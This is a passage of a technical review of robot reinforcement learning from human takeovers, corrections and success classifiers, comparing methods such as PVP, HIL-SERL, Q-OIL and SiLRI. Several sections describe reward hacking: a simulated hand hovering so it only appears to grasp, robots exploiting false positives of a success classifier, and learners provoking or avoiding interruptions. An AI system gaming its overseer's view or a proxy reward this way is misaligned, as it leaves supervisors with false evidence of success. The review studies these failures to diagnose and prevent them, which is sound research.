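None of these robots learned from takeovers, though doing so might have helped. If a car sits at a green light and the supervisor presses the accelerator, the log gains a step where the previous action was braking and the right one is accelerating. A demonstration contains only one such step per light. De Haan and colleagues use expert advice in much the same way, but more selectively. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then ask the expert about the states where the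 network's actions differ most between subsets.

Takeovers probably don't solve the problem completely. Once a person has control, each action tends to resemble the last, so most of a long correction again rewards the policy for repeating the previous action. The policy can also rely on a cue that every takeover shares, such as one robot's surroundings, which may be why the stool-assembly policy in the fleet study failed on other robots.

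### How little action error reveals

If a robot can predict the expert's actions well and still fail, action error is a doubtful way to choose between policies. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested how well action error predicts success on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The 82 policies were of four kinds, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Cowling compared their action error on 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 attempts on the real arm.

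More demonstrations lowered the error and raised success, so lower error was correlated with higher success within each kind of policy. But the correlation was no stronger than the number of demonstrations alone would produce, and it disappeared among policies trained on the same demonstrations.

Across kinds of policy, the ranking by error was nearly the reverse of the ranking by success. The policy with the lowest error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of attempts the arm never left its resting position. The recordings began before the demonstrator moved, so the policy learned to stay at rest whenever the arm was at rest. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this problem, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. After Cowling cut the idle moments from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, while the measured error got slightly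 worse.

The ranking is upside down partly because the error was measured over different numbers of steps. It covered the steps each robot would execute before planning again, which was 24 for the diffusion policy and 100 for another, and errors grow further into the future. Two vision-language-action models with the same span of 50 steps allow a fairer comparison. Their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but one succeeded 38% of the time and the other 73%. Among attempts in which the arm moved, the rates were 71% and 73%. Action error was therefore a useful indicator of how well the arm did the task once it had started, but not of whether it would start.

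The room was also darker during the tests than during the demonstrations, and the arm started more often when the light was brighter. The tests covered only one task and one arm, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other robots, but the same blind spot should appear wherever the validation data come only from attempts that went as planned.

*Critical Interval MSE* (2026) counts only the errors in the parts of a task that matter most. This measure tracked success better than the raw error did, both in simulation and on real robots, but it can still be misleading for a policy that solves the task in a valid way nobody demonstrated.

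### A supervisor who objects to difference

Supervisors can make the same misjudgement. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that tries to overtake a slow vehicle, while the teacher, a trained policy standing in for a person, would follow it. If the teacher takes over whenever the learner acts differently, the car will never overtake.

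They compare two takeover rules. With π_h for the teacher's policy and π_r for the learner's, the action rule is

take over if E[ln π_r(a | s)] < ε, averaged over the teacher's actions a

and the value rule, which resembles RLIF's value-gap rule, is

take over if V_h(s) − E[Q_h(s, a)] > ε, averaged over the learner's actions a

V_h and Q_h are values calculated as if the teacher acts from then on. Each rule has its own threshold ε. Suppose the teacher always follows, and the learner follows with probability 0.1 and otherwise overtakes. The logarithm of 0.1 is −2.3, so with a threshold of −1 the action rule triggers a takeover. If following is worth 10 and overtaking 12, the learner's choice is worth 11.8 on average, more than the teacher's 10, so the value rule does not trigger a takeover.

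Xue and colleagues prove a bound for each rule. Let J(π_mix) be the return of the teacher and learner together during training, and J(π_h) the return of the teacher alone. Under the action rule,

J(π_h) − D ≤ J(π_mix) ≤ J(π_h) + D, where D = √2 · R_max · √(H − ε) / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward for one step and H is the average entropy of the teacher's policy. Under the value rule,

J(π_mix) ≥ J(π_h) − ε / (1 − γ)

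(The paper also multiplies D and the last term by 1 − β, where β is a weighted takeover rate.)

The action rule sets both a lower and an upper bound on how well the teacher and learner perform when acting together, while the value rule sets only a lower bound. The value rule therefore lets a learner surpass its teacher if it can, whereas the action rule keeps the training data close to the teacher's level. The direction of this result matters more than its size, because with γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and H − ε = 1, D is about 14,000, although no policy can earn more than 100. The upper bound doesn't apply to the learner alone, so a learner with a task reward might still surpass the teacher, but it would have to discover the better behaviour without ever being allowed to carry it out.

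The value rule may still block overtaking. Q_h assumes that the teacher takes the next action, and a teacher that avoids overtaking might steer straight back into the lane, which makes the first step look like a pointless swerve. Manoeuvres whose benefit comes only after several unusual steps are the hardest for this supervisor to recognise.

In MetaDrive, Xue and colleagues tested their value-based method, TS2C, with strong, medium and weak teachers, and the learner did well with all three. Under an older method with a rule much like the action rule, the learner stayed close to the level of the medium and weak teachers. The two methods differ in other ways, so a version of TS2C that used the action rule is a better test of the rule itself, and that version did badly. The older method did better than TS2C only on a pendulum task with a one-dimensional action, where small adjustments to the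 teacher's action were enough.

All of the teachers were trained policies, and TS2C also learned from a task reward. Human teachers may follow either rule, depending on their instructions. In the PVP study, Peng and colleagues encouraged participants to step in if the car was in danger, broke traffic rules, or did something they would not have done themselves. The last condition is close to the action rule. PVP gives the rejected action −1 whatever the reason for the takeover, so a harmless overtaking manoeuvre gets the same label as one that would have ended in a crash. This may discard good behaviour, given that the final policies in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues often departed from the corrections without losing value.

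### When the expert is wrong

PVP's +1 has the opposite problem, since it assumes that the human's action is good. Peng and colleagues list this as a limitation and write that their Appendix D will show how poor human behaviour damages learning. The appendix contains no experiment on this. It proves a bound on how often the car does something the person does not want while the two share control:

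discounted number of unwanted actions ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Here ε limits how often the human's own actions are unwanted, κ limits how often an unwanted robot action goes uncorrected, and ψ is the takeover rate. If κ is 1%, ε is 5%, γ is 0.99 and ψ is 37% (PVP's takeover rate in MetaDrive), the bound is 2.85 out of a possible 100. If the takeover rate falls to 5%, the bound falls to 1.25, most of which comes from unwanted robot actions that the person didn't correct.

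This is a reasonable account of safety during training, but it doesn't address what the critic learns from a bad correction. PVP's label loss shows that more directly. Suppose that in some state people chose an action n_h times and overrode it n_r times. The value that minimises the loss is

Q = (n_h − n_r) / (n_h + n_r)

An action that people chose three times and overrode once gets a value of 0.5, whether it always works or never does. The temporal-difference loss changes this value somewhat, but it contains no task reward that could show whether the action works.

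Evidence that wrong experts do harm comes from the RLIF simulations, where HG-DAgger did worse than plain cloning when it copied a weak expert's corrections. The PVP study's closest equivalent is its gamepad tests, but there people exaggerated their inputs rather than making wrong decisions. PVP coped well with the exaggeration, yet a person who consistently brakes when the car should swerve would still teach it to brake.

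### What the supervisor cannot see

Even a skilled and tolerant supervisor can judge only what is visible. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, guided only by people's choices between short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The clips gave people too little sense of depth to tell the difference.

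If a label depends only on what the supervisor sees, two attempts that look the same get the same label, whatever happened to the object. A worse attempt can even get a better label if it looks better. Suppose a robot has two ways to plug in a cable. The first seats the plug properly, but the arm blocks the camera at the end, and an uneasy supervisor takes over half the time. The second leaves the plug resting against the socket in plain view, where it looks finished, and the supervisor takes over only 10% of the time. With a penalty of 1 per takeover, the method that works scores −0.5 on average and the one that fails scores −0.1.

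None of the work covered here has shown a robot learning such a trick from takeovers, but the conditions for it are common. Supervisors may have a poor view of a plug, as may have happened in the GAINS experiments, or be unable to tell what a robot hand is touching.

The supervisor may also be unable to see the action being rejected. PVP's formulas describe a supervisor who responds to the state and to the action the robot is about to take. But Peng and colleagues displayed that action only in a simple grid game, because the driving tasks moved too fast to read it. The drivers reacted to what the car had already begun to do, and PVP assigned the −1 to a proposed action they had never seen. PPL's display of the predicted path and the headset used by Jiang and colleagues both reduce this problem, at least for failures visible in the robot's path.

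### When interruptions bias what is learned

Takeovers can distort learning even if nobody labels them, because they change what happens after the robot's actions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked when a learner can be stopped repeatedly without learning to prevent or seek the stops.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When the operator intervenes at time t, the agent follows an interruption policy with probability θ_t and its own policy otherwise. The agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns a policy that would earn the highest possible reward once the interruptions ended.

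*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that θ_t has to stay below 1 so that the agent sometimes continues, and has to approach 1 over time so that the operator eventually has full control. The agent also has to keep exploring. Under these conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributes this to Q-learning being off-policy. Sarsa, a similar algorithm that learns from the actions actually executed, needs a modification to be safely interruptible.

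In the earlier example of two routes, the short route past the glass is worth 0.66 and the long one 0.43. Suppose the supervisor now ends half of the attempts on the short route, so that those attempts return 0. Sarsa averages these in and values the short route at 0.33, so the robot learns to take the long one. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best next action, whatever the supervisor made the robot do, so it still values the short route at 0.66 as long as the robot sometimes gets to finish it.

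Deleting the interrupted attempts is not a safe alternative. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how this can make a learner prefer the action that leads to interruptions. Suppose a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and a dangerous spot the other half, and the supervisor always steps in at the dangerous spot. Once those attempts are deleted, the log contains only successes for the shortcut.

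Robots that learn from takeovers rarely meet the conditions for indifference to them. They obey the supervisor from the start, so where the supervisor always steps in, the learner never sees what would have happened otherwise. Most methods also aren't meant to make the learner indifferent. RLIF's −1 reward gives it a reason to avoid takeovers, and the +1 reward gave it a reason to provoke them. HIL-SERL comes closer to indifference because it uses a task reward and off-policy updates. TS2C's updates use the next action from the combined teacher-learner policy, so the learner's value estimates include the benefit of the teacher's rescues, much as Sarsa's would. TS2C also penalises the step before a takeover, which has the opposite effect, but the two aren't guaranteed to cancel out.

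### Telling the causes apart

Three measurements together narrow down the cause. Action agreement is how closely the robot's actions match held-out expert actions. The takeover rate comes from supervised attempts. Unsupervised success must come from attempts where nobody can step in, with an outcome check that doesn't rely on the supervisor's view. "High" and "low" are relative to a comparable policy on the same task.

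The last column gives the setting in which researchers observed the main part of the pattern, though few took all three measurements. "Inferred" means the explanation follows from the arguments above, but none of these studies tested it.

| Action agreement | Takeover rate | Unsupervised success | Likely explanation | Test to confirm it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The robot is competent, or relies on a cue that still holds | Swap the cue, such as the background or object colour | Real robot, trained without takeovers |
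| High | Low | Low | The supervisor can't see the failure, or shares the expert's mistake | Add a sensor or a second camera, and test the expert alone | Inferred; simulated hand for the hidden failure |
| High | High | Low | The robot acts on the wrong cue, or never starts | Start from rest, and hide one input at a time | Real robot for agreement and success; driving game for takeovers |
| High | High | High | The supervisor is nervous or steps in out of habit | Have the supervisor signal without taking control, and let the attempt finish | Inferred |
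| Low | Low | High | The robot found another valid solution | Compare its outcomes and completion times with the expert's | Simulation with human supervisors |
| Low | High | High | The supervisor objects to difference | Repeat with takeovers based on value | Inferred from simulations with trained teachers |
| Low | Low | Low | The robot avoids takeovers by staying out of trouble | Tell the supervisor to step in for lack of progress too | Simulation |
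| Low | High | Low | The robot has not learned the task, or provokes takeovers | Remove any reward for takeovers and retrain | Simulation |

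## Letting task results correct the labels

Success without supervision is a good test of a robot and can also be used in training. If the robot receives a task reward, a good result can raise the value of an action the supervisor rejected, and a bad result can lower the value of a correction. Methods that combine task rewards with takeovers differ in how much weight they give to results that conflict with the human's judgment.

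### Corrections as ordinary data

HIL-SERL does not label takeovers. Its only reward comes from the success classifier, and its critic learns from every transition by the usual temporal-difference update, whether the human or the robot was in control. The policy maximises the critic's value estimate, Q, plus an entropy bonus that rewards randomness in its actions. Corrections matter because they take the robot to successes it would not have reached alone, and because half of every batch is drawn from the buffer that holds them.

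The value of a clumsy correction therefore depends only on its result. In the ten-step log, the human's action at s₄ has a value of about 0.59. If the learner finds an action there that leads to success three steps sooner, that action has a value of 0.81, and the policy switches to it because nothing in the training ties the policy to the human's choice.

Luo and colleagues used HIL-SERL on tasks such as fitting a timing belt with two arms, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Almost all the policies reached near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as policies that imitated the same amount of human data, and they finished 1.8 times as fast. The speed suggests that training on task results led the policies to depart from what the demonstrators did, because a policy that only copies people would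 not be expected to work faster than they do.

HIL-SERL does not use information about when the supervisor stepped in or what the learner had proposed at that moment. *ReF-HIL* criticises it for ignoring the judgement behind a takeover. In the ten-step log, the attempt succeeds despite the drift at transition 3, so the critic has no basis for rating the drift badly until it has data from an attempt that went straight to the hole. Learning to rate the drift correctly can take a long time when the only reward comes at the end.

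### A bonus that does not spread

Q-OIL, the algorithm that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, speeds this up by adding a small bonus b to the reward on every step under human control. The naive +1 reward for human control taught robots to seek takeovers, because the bonus spread back to the mistakes that caused them. Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics with different targets:

Q_task: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

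Q_opt: r + b·[human in control] + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The second critic adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the first critic, which includes no bonus. The policy maximises Q_opt, with a small cloning term (weight 0.1) that favours the human's actions.

The table shows the effect on the ten-step log with b = 0.1, assuming that the policy would repeat the logged actions.

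| Transition | In control | Task reward only | One critic with the bonus | Q_opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | robot (drift) | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 3 | robot (drift) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 4 | human | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 5 | human | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 6 | human | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 7 | robot | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A single critic adds 0.244 to the value of transition 3, which led to the takeover, while separate critics add nothing. This can change what the robot learns. Suppose that going straight from s₂ would finish the task in six transitions, which is worth 0.59. Under Q-OIL, drifting is worth 0.48, so the robot goes straight. With a single critic, drifting is worth 0.70, so the robot drifts and waits for the human to take over.

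Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this with their simulated supervisor, varying the bonus b from 0.01 to 0.5. Success stayed stable across that range with two critics, but with one it fell as the bonus grew. In a simpler test on a 20 × 20 grid, the single critic overestimated the value of every square the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck before reaching the goal.

The bonus also fades by itself, but less fully than they argue. Takeovers become rarer, so bonus steps make up less and less of the data. But the old transitions keep their bonus, and if the learner never takes the human's action in those states, no data without the bonus dilutes it. This can leave a small bias towards the human's action. With the usual settings (b = 0.025, γ = 0.99), the bonus outweighs a delay of two or three steps near the goal, or about seven steps if success is a hundred steps away.

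The four-person comparison used to check the takeover rules gave each method 8,000 steps to learn to lift a block and 12,000 to learn to move a can. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed the fewest takeovers. HG-DAgger made some progress but copied poor corrections too closely. HIL-SERL and RLIF did not finish learning within these limits. For HIL-SERL, this shows a slow start but doesn't show that it would have performed worse with more training.

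One person supervised all the training on a single real arm. Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the other methods' on three tasks, including unbuttoning a shirt, with almost 30% less human effort.

The clearest evidence that the bonus helps comes from two tasks with a two-armed robot, because the competing method was nearly the same algorithm without the bonus. Both methods started from a vision-language-action model trained on 25 demonstrations and learned small adjustments to its actions without changing the model itself.

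| Task | Trials per method | Without the bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 0% | 50% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 10 | 30% | 70% |

The difference on the backpack task is too large to be due to chance in the trials, but the difference on the pouring task, seven successes against three, could be. Judging by the takeover counts, each method appears to have been trained only once on each task, so variation between training runs could also explain part of either difference.

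### Staying close where people agree

Q-OIL applies the same bonus and cloning weight in every state. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, argue that the right balance between copying and trial and error depends on the state. They recorded 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook. People acted almost identically when picking up the knot, but differed a lot in the parts that needed precision. The paper's method, SiLRI, keeps the learner's actions close to the human's only where human actions are consistent.

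SiLRI first fits a model to the demonstrations and corrections that gives, for each state, the average human action β(s) and its spread σ(s). It then maximises the task return under a constraint:

‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κσ(s) for every state s

To enforce this, a separate network learns a multiplier λ(s), which sets the strength of the pull towards the human in each state. The policy minimises

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s))

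The multiplier rises when the squared distance to the human's average action exceeds κσ(s) + 0.1, and falls otherwise. With κ = 6, the threshold is 0.22 in a state with a spread σ(s) of 0.02, and 1.3 in a state with a spread of 0.2. If the learner's squared distance is 0.5 in both, SiLRI pulls it back towards the human's action in the first state and lets the critic guide it in the second. Zhao and colleagues show curves for two tasks, in which the average multiplier rose above 1 early in training and later settled at about 0.3, so the emphasis moved from copying the human to task results.

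But consistent corrections can still be bad. If an operator always approaches the hook from the same bad angle, the spread is small, and SiLRI keeps the learner within a tolerance of that angle even if a different one would earn more task reward. Inconsistent corrections do less harm. If people grip an object sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right, the average is a useless position in between, but the spread is large, so the constraint is loose.

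Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight real-world tasks with two kinds of robot arm. It reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. They also ran 15 trials per task and condition in which they moved the object while the robot was working.

| Task | HG-DAgger, undisturbed / disturbed | HIL-SERL, undisturbed / disturbed | SiLRI, undisturbed / disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93% / 7% | 93% / 33% | 100% / 93% |
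| Push a T-shaped block | 53% / 27% | 27% / 20% | 67% / 47% |
| Hang the knot | 53% / 27% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 53% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87% / 27% | 47% / 27% | 87% / 80% |

HIL-SERL looks much weaker here than in its original experiments. Zhao and colleagues let objects move up to 30 cm and rotate freely, whereas earlier work typically limited movement to less than 10 cm. A learner without an imitation term has to explore all of this larger space. On the knot task, HG-DAgger's success rate fell during training as poor corrections accumulated.

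On the bin task, removing the task reward from SiLRI sharply reduced performance. Without imitation, the policy ended up about as good but took 13 minutes longer to get there. A constant multiplier of 0.5 gave the same fast start, but success fell later as more poor corrections came in. Imitation therefore mainly saved time, while the task reward limited the harm from imitating poor corrections.

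Zhao and colleagues had found that frequent takeovers made the learner dependent on help, so they wrote a procedure limiting when operators stepped in during these experiments. The operator completes the first three to five attempts by hand. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets the attempt run until time is up, and steps in early only if the same mistake happens twice in the same place. A step without a takeover may therefore be a serious mistake. SiLRI is unaffected because it doesn't use the timing of takeovers, but RLIF or PVP would mislabel such a log.

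*ReF-HIL* replaces the pull towards the human with a boundary. One network learns a reference action for each state from successful human experience, and another learns which actions are close to what people have done. Inside that neighbourhood the critic alone decides. Outside it, an action a gets the value

B(s) − (c + ‖a − a_ref‖²)

where B(s) is the value of the reference action a_ref and c is the cost of one step. Everything outside therefore ranks below the reference. Successful human experience also sets a floor under B(s), so the critic cannot undervalue what is known to work. And because the method does use the timing of takeovers, it ranks up to ten of the robot's steps before each one below the reference.

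On five real tasks, this method reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes and finished between 91.7% and 100%, with better overall results than HIL-SERL and SiLRI. The tradeoff is that the robot can refine the human's solution but is unlikely to discover a different one, because a grip nobody has used, such as one from the side, stays outside the boundary.

### Corrections as directions

A correction can also shape the policy without serving as a target. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store the rejected action with the human's and use the pair only to update the policy. The critic learns from executed actions and the task reward alone, so the labels cannot distort its values as they can in PVP. The policy maximises the critic's value and also minimises

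g(s) · (‖a − a_h‖ − ‖a − a_r‖)

where a is the learner's current action, a_h the human's, a_r the rejected one, and g(s) a learned gate between 0 and 1.

Suppose the robot proposed going straight and the human steered 10 degrees left. The bracketed term is 10 if the learner still goes straight, 0 if it steers 5 degrees left, and −10 if it steers 10 or 15 degrees left. The loss therefore pushes the learner as far as the human's action and is flat beyond it, so the critic determines whether the learner should steer further. When movement has several dimensions, the learner has this freedom only along the line from the rejected action through the human's.

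The gate is supposed to close once the learner has outgrown the correction. During training, its target in states with a takeover is

σ(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a))

and its target everywhere else is 0. But the first target hardly moves. Success gives a reward of 1, so apart from the randomness bonus all values lie between 0 and 1, and the target has to stay between 0.27 and 0.73. If the human's action at s₄ is worth 0.59 and the learner's 0.35, the target is 0.56. If the learner improves to 0.66, the target falls only to 0.48. The task result weakens the pull of an outdated correction but does not remove it.

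An experiment by Mo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On a bell-pressing task, they replaced the gate's critic-based target with a constant 0.5 in states where people had stepped in, and still trained the gate towards 0 elsewhere. Success stayed at 100%, though the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. When they fixed the gate at 0.5 everywhere instead of learning it, success fell to 76%. Limiting the correction to the states where people had stepped in seems to matter more than using the critic to estimate how good the correction was. Without the task reward, success was 34%.

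The table gives success rates without supervision on three real tasks.

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| PVP, adapted | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

On the sandbag task, Mo and colleagues also tested deliberately coarse corrections, in which the operator only moved the robot away from danger instead of steering it towards the goal. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. One would expect this if SiLRI copies the correction and OHP-RL mostly takes a direction from it.

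The bell task also shows why task results should not always override the labels. A robot trained without the preference term tended to slide in sideways near the bell, where it could tip the bell over. Pressing the bell earns the full reward whether the arm comes from the side or from above. The operator's corrections moved the arm back above the bell, adding a requirement that was missing from the task reward.

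### When the reward is wrong too

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, assume that the human's corrections and the proxy reward are both flawed. If the two go wrong in different situations, each can make up for the other. In their method, ICoPro, a person reviews recorded stretches of behaviour instead of taking over live, and names a better action where one seems wrong. People do this for at most 1% of the steps.

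ICoPro turns each correction into a margin loss on the critic:

max over a of [Q(s, a) + C·(1 if a ≠ a_h, otherwise 0)] − Q(s, a_h)

Suppose C = 0.1, the human's action has a value of 0.5, and the best alternative has a value of 0.7. The loss is 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3, and it reaches zero once the value of the human's action is 0.1 above that of the best alternative. This loss fixes the order of the actions but not their values, so the reward can still determine the scale, whereas PVP's labels of +1 and −1 fix both the order and the values. When Jiang and colleagues adapted PVP to their setting, it did badly with and without the reward, and they attribute this to the fixed values.

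ICoPro alternates between two training phases. The first fits the critic to the corrections alone. The second combines the margin loss with ordinary temporal-difference updates on the flawed reward, and these updates carry the effect of each correction to earlier states. In the second phase, ICoPro also treats the critic's own preferred actions in uncorrected states as weak corrections, which keeps the policy from changing too fast.

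On most of the Atari games tested, ICoPro scored higher than methods that used only the reward or only the corrections. In the boxing game, it scored 61.5, compared with 2.0 for reward alone and 25.0 for a version of HG-DAgger. These results are a weak test of the main idea because the simulated person was a program trained on the same flawed reward. The corrections and the reward were therefore unlikely to conflict over the goal, and the corrections mostly passed on the benefit of longer training.

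A highway-driving simulator is a better test, because the simulated person had learned from a different reward. ICoPro's driving came close to that person's under all the flawed rewards tried, while learning from reward alone was unreliable. ICoPro also coped with random errors in up to a quarter of the corrections. In a small test with human corrections, the reward was only a penalty for crashing, which a car can avoid by driving slowly. With 500 corrections, ICoPro's car learned to overtake at high speed and crashed in 22% of attempts. A car trained by cloning the same corrections drove slightly slower and crashed in 41%.

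Random errors are easy to handle because they have no pattern for the learner to pick up. ICoPro does not help when the person and the reward are wrong about the same thing.

### Takeovers by a model

All these methods still need somebody to watch the robot. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, train a model to do most of the watching while HIL-SERL trains the robot. A value function first learns from recorded attempts to estimate progress V, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a successful attempt and stays at 0 in a failed one. The model then computes a risk from the last eight steps:

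R = (1 − V_t) · Σ 0.9ⁱ · (0.005 − ΔV_{t−i}), for i = 0, …, 7

ΔV is the change in value over one step. The model takes over when σ(R) reaches 0.5, meaning R is at least zero. By this formula, it takes over when the weighted average gain falls below 0.005 per step. A successful attempt of 100 steps gains 0.01 per step, so the robot can slow to half that pace before the model takes over. In an attempt of more than 200 steps, even steady progress would be slow enough to trigger a takeover.

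To make the correction, the model looks up a similar situation in a memory of 120 to 240 recoveries per task. Its goal is the state that the earlier recovery reached, and it produces eight actions towards that state. A person can still take over if this fails.

Over five real tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL alone to 14.6%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 trials per task, this gain could be chance. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two methods on a partly different set of tasks and found the same average success for both, 83.67%. The share of steps under human control was still lower, at 18.8% compared with 54.0% for HIL-SERL alone.

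UniIntervene's model stays fixed while the robot improves, but UniIntervene++ learns during training when to hand over control. At each decision point, a scheduler chooses among the learner, a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, and a program written for the task, which can, for example, reopen the gripper and retry a grasp. The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus a penalty for each use of assistance. The scheduler must also periodically let the learner act alone for a while, which shows how well it does without help.

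Average success rose to 89.67%, and people controlled only 0.77% of steps. But people and programs together controlled 56% of steps, about as much as people alone did under HIL-SERL, so the system mostly moved work from the operator to the programs and did not reduce the total help the learner needed during training. Somebody also had to supply the task program. When Lin and colleagues tried two tasks without it, the learner never succeeded at either. The help did decrease over time. On a ring-transfer task, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its unsupervised success rose from 0% to 88%.

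A person who stops the robot adds a judgement that the reward may not contain, as with the arm sliding sideways into the bell. In UniIntervene, a model issues the takeovers, and they reflect only what its value function learned from successes and failures. The examples used to train the trigger also came from that function. A program chose them by marking the steps where the estimated value declined, stayed flat or dropped sharply. Deng and colleagues report that the trigger scored 0.88 out of 1 at finding such steps, but this measures agreement with the value function, not with people.

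If RLIF trained on these takeovers, the robot would learn to keep the value estimate rising, whether or not it was making real progress. UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ avoid this because they don't penalise the learner for a takeover and still use the task reward to value corrections. But Lin and colleagues store the programs' actions alongside the human corrections, in the buffer that HIL-SERL reserves for demonstrations. They acknowledge that the task program can finish without completing the task. Only the success detector distinguishes its successful runs from its failed ones.

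### The detector is a proxy as well

The task reward in most of these systems comes from a classifier run on camera images, so strictly speaking, the robot learns to make the classifier output "success". *PAKT* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the reward is 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.85.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a classifier with up to 95% precision in offline tests can still make many mistakes during training. This may be because small error rates add up over an attempt. If a classifier wrongly reports success on one image in a thousand, and the errors are independent, an attempt of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of at least one false success. If the untrained robot really succeeds in 5% of attempts, false successes outnumber real ones by almost two to one. In practice, errors cluster because a misleading view tends to last for several images. Clustering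 reduces the number of affected attempts, but the robot can learn to reproduce the misleading view.

False successes do more damage than missed successes in at least one setting. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) added errors to a detector that signals when a robot should move on to its next instruction. A 10% error rate did no harm. At 30% and 50%, false successes hurt performance badly, while missed successes had a moderate effect, perhaps because the detector could soon check again. In reinforcement learning, a false success also ends the attempt and rewards whatever the robot did before it. *Robometer* (2026), which uses general-purpose reward models to detect success, reports many false positives during online training.

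*CriticHack* (2026) has the most direct evidence that robots learn to exploit such errors. Before training, its policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts at a simulated drawer task and acted on the wrong object in 14.1%. Five training runs with the Robometer reward model raised both figures. Five runs with the simulator's true reward raised success at least as much but left wrong-object failures unchanged. Three more runs with each reward showed the same pattern, as did three with a second reward model. Nobody supervised these robots. A person who saw the arm reach for the wrong drawer would probably have taken over, so takeovers can also correct the task reward.

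In SiLRI, the operator presses a pedal to correct the success classifier when it is wrong, and the system retrains the classifier on the corrected examples. This makes the task reward more accurate but less independent of the supervisor, who now decides both when to take over and what counts as success. If a plug is only resting against its socket but looks inserted, the operator will not press the pedal, and the classifier will learn to accept that position as success.

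Catching such failures takes information that neither the operator nor the camera has, which can be hard to get. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tested in simulation whether a robot's own joint readings could distinguish real successes from false ones. The readings did differ, but only by about one part in a thousand in speed, which is too little for a real robot's sensors to detect. For a plug, checking whether current flows would show whether the insertion had succeeded.
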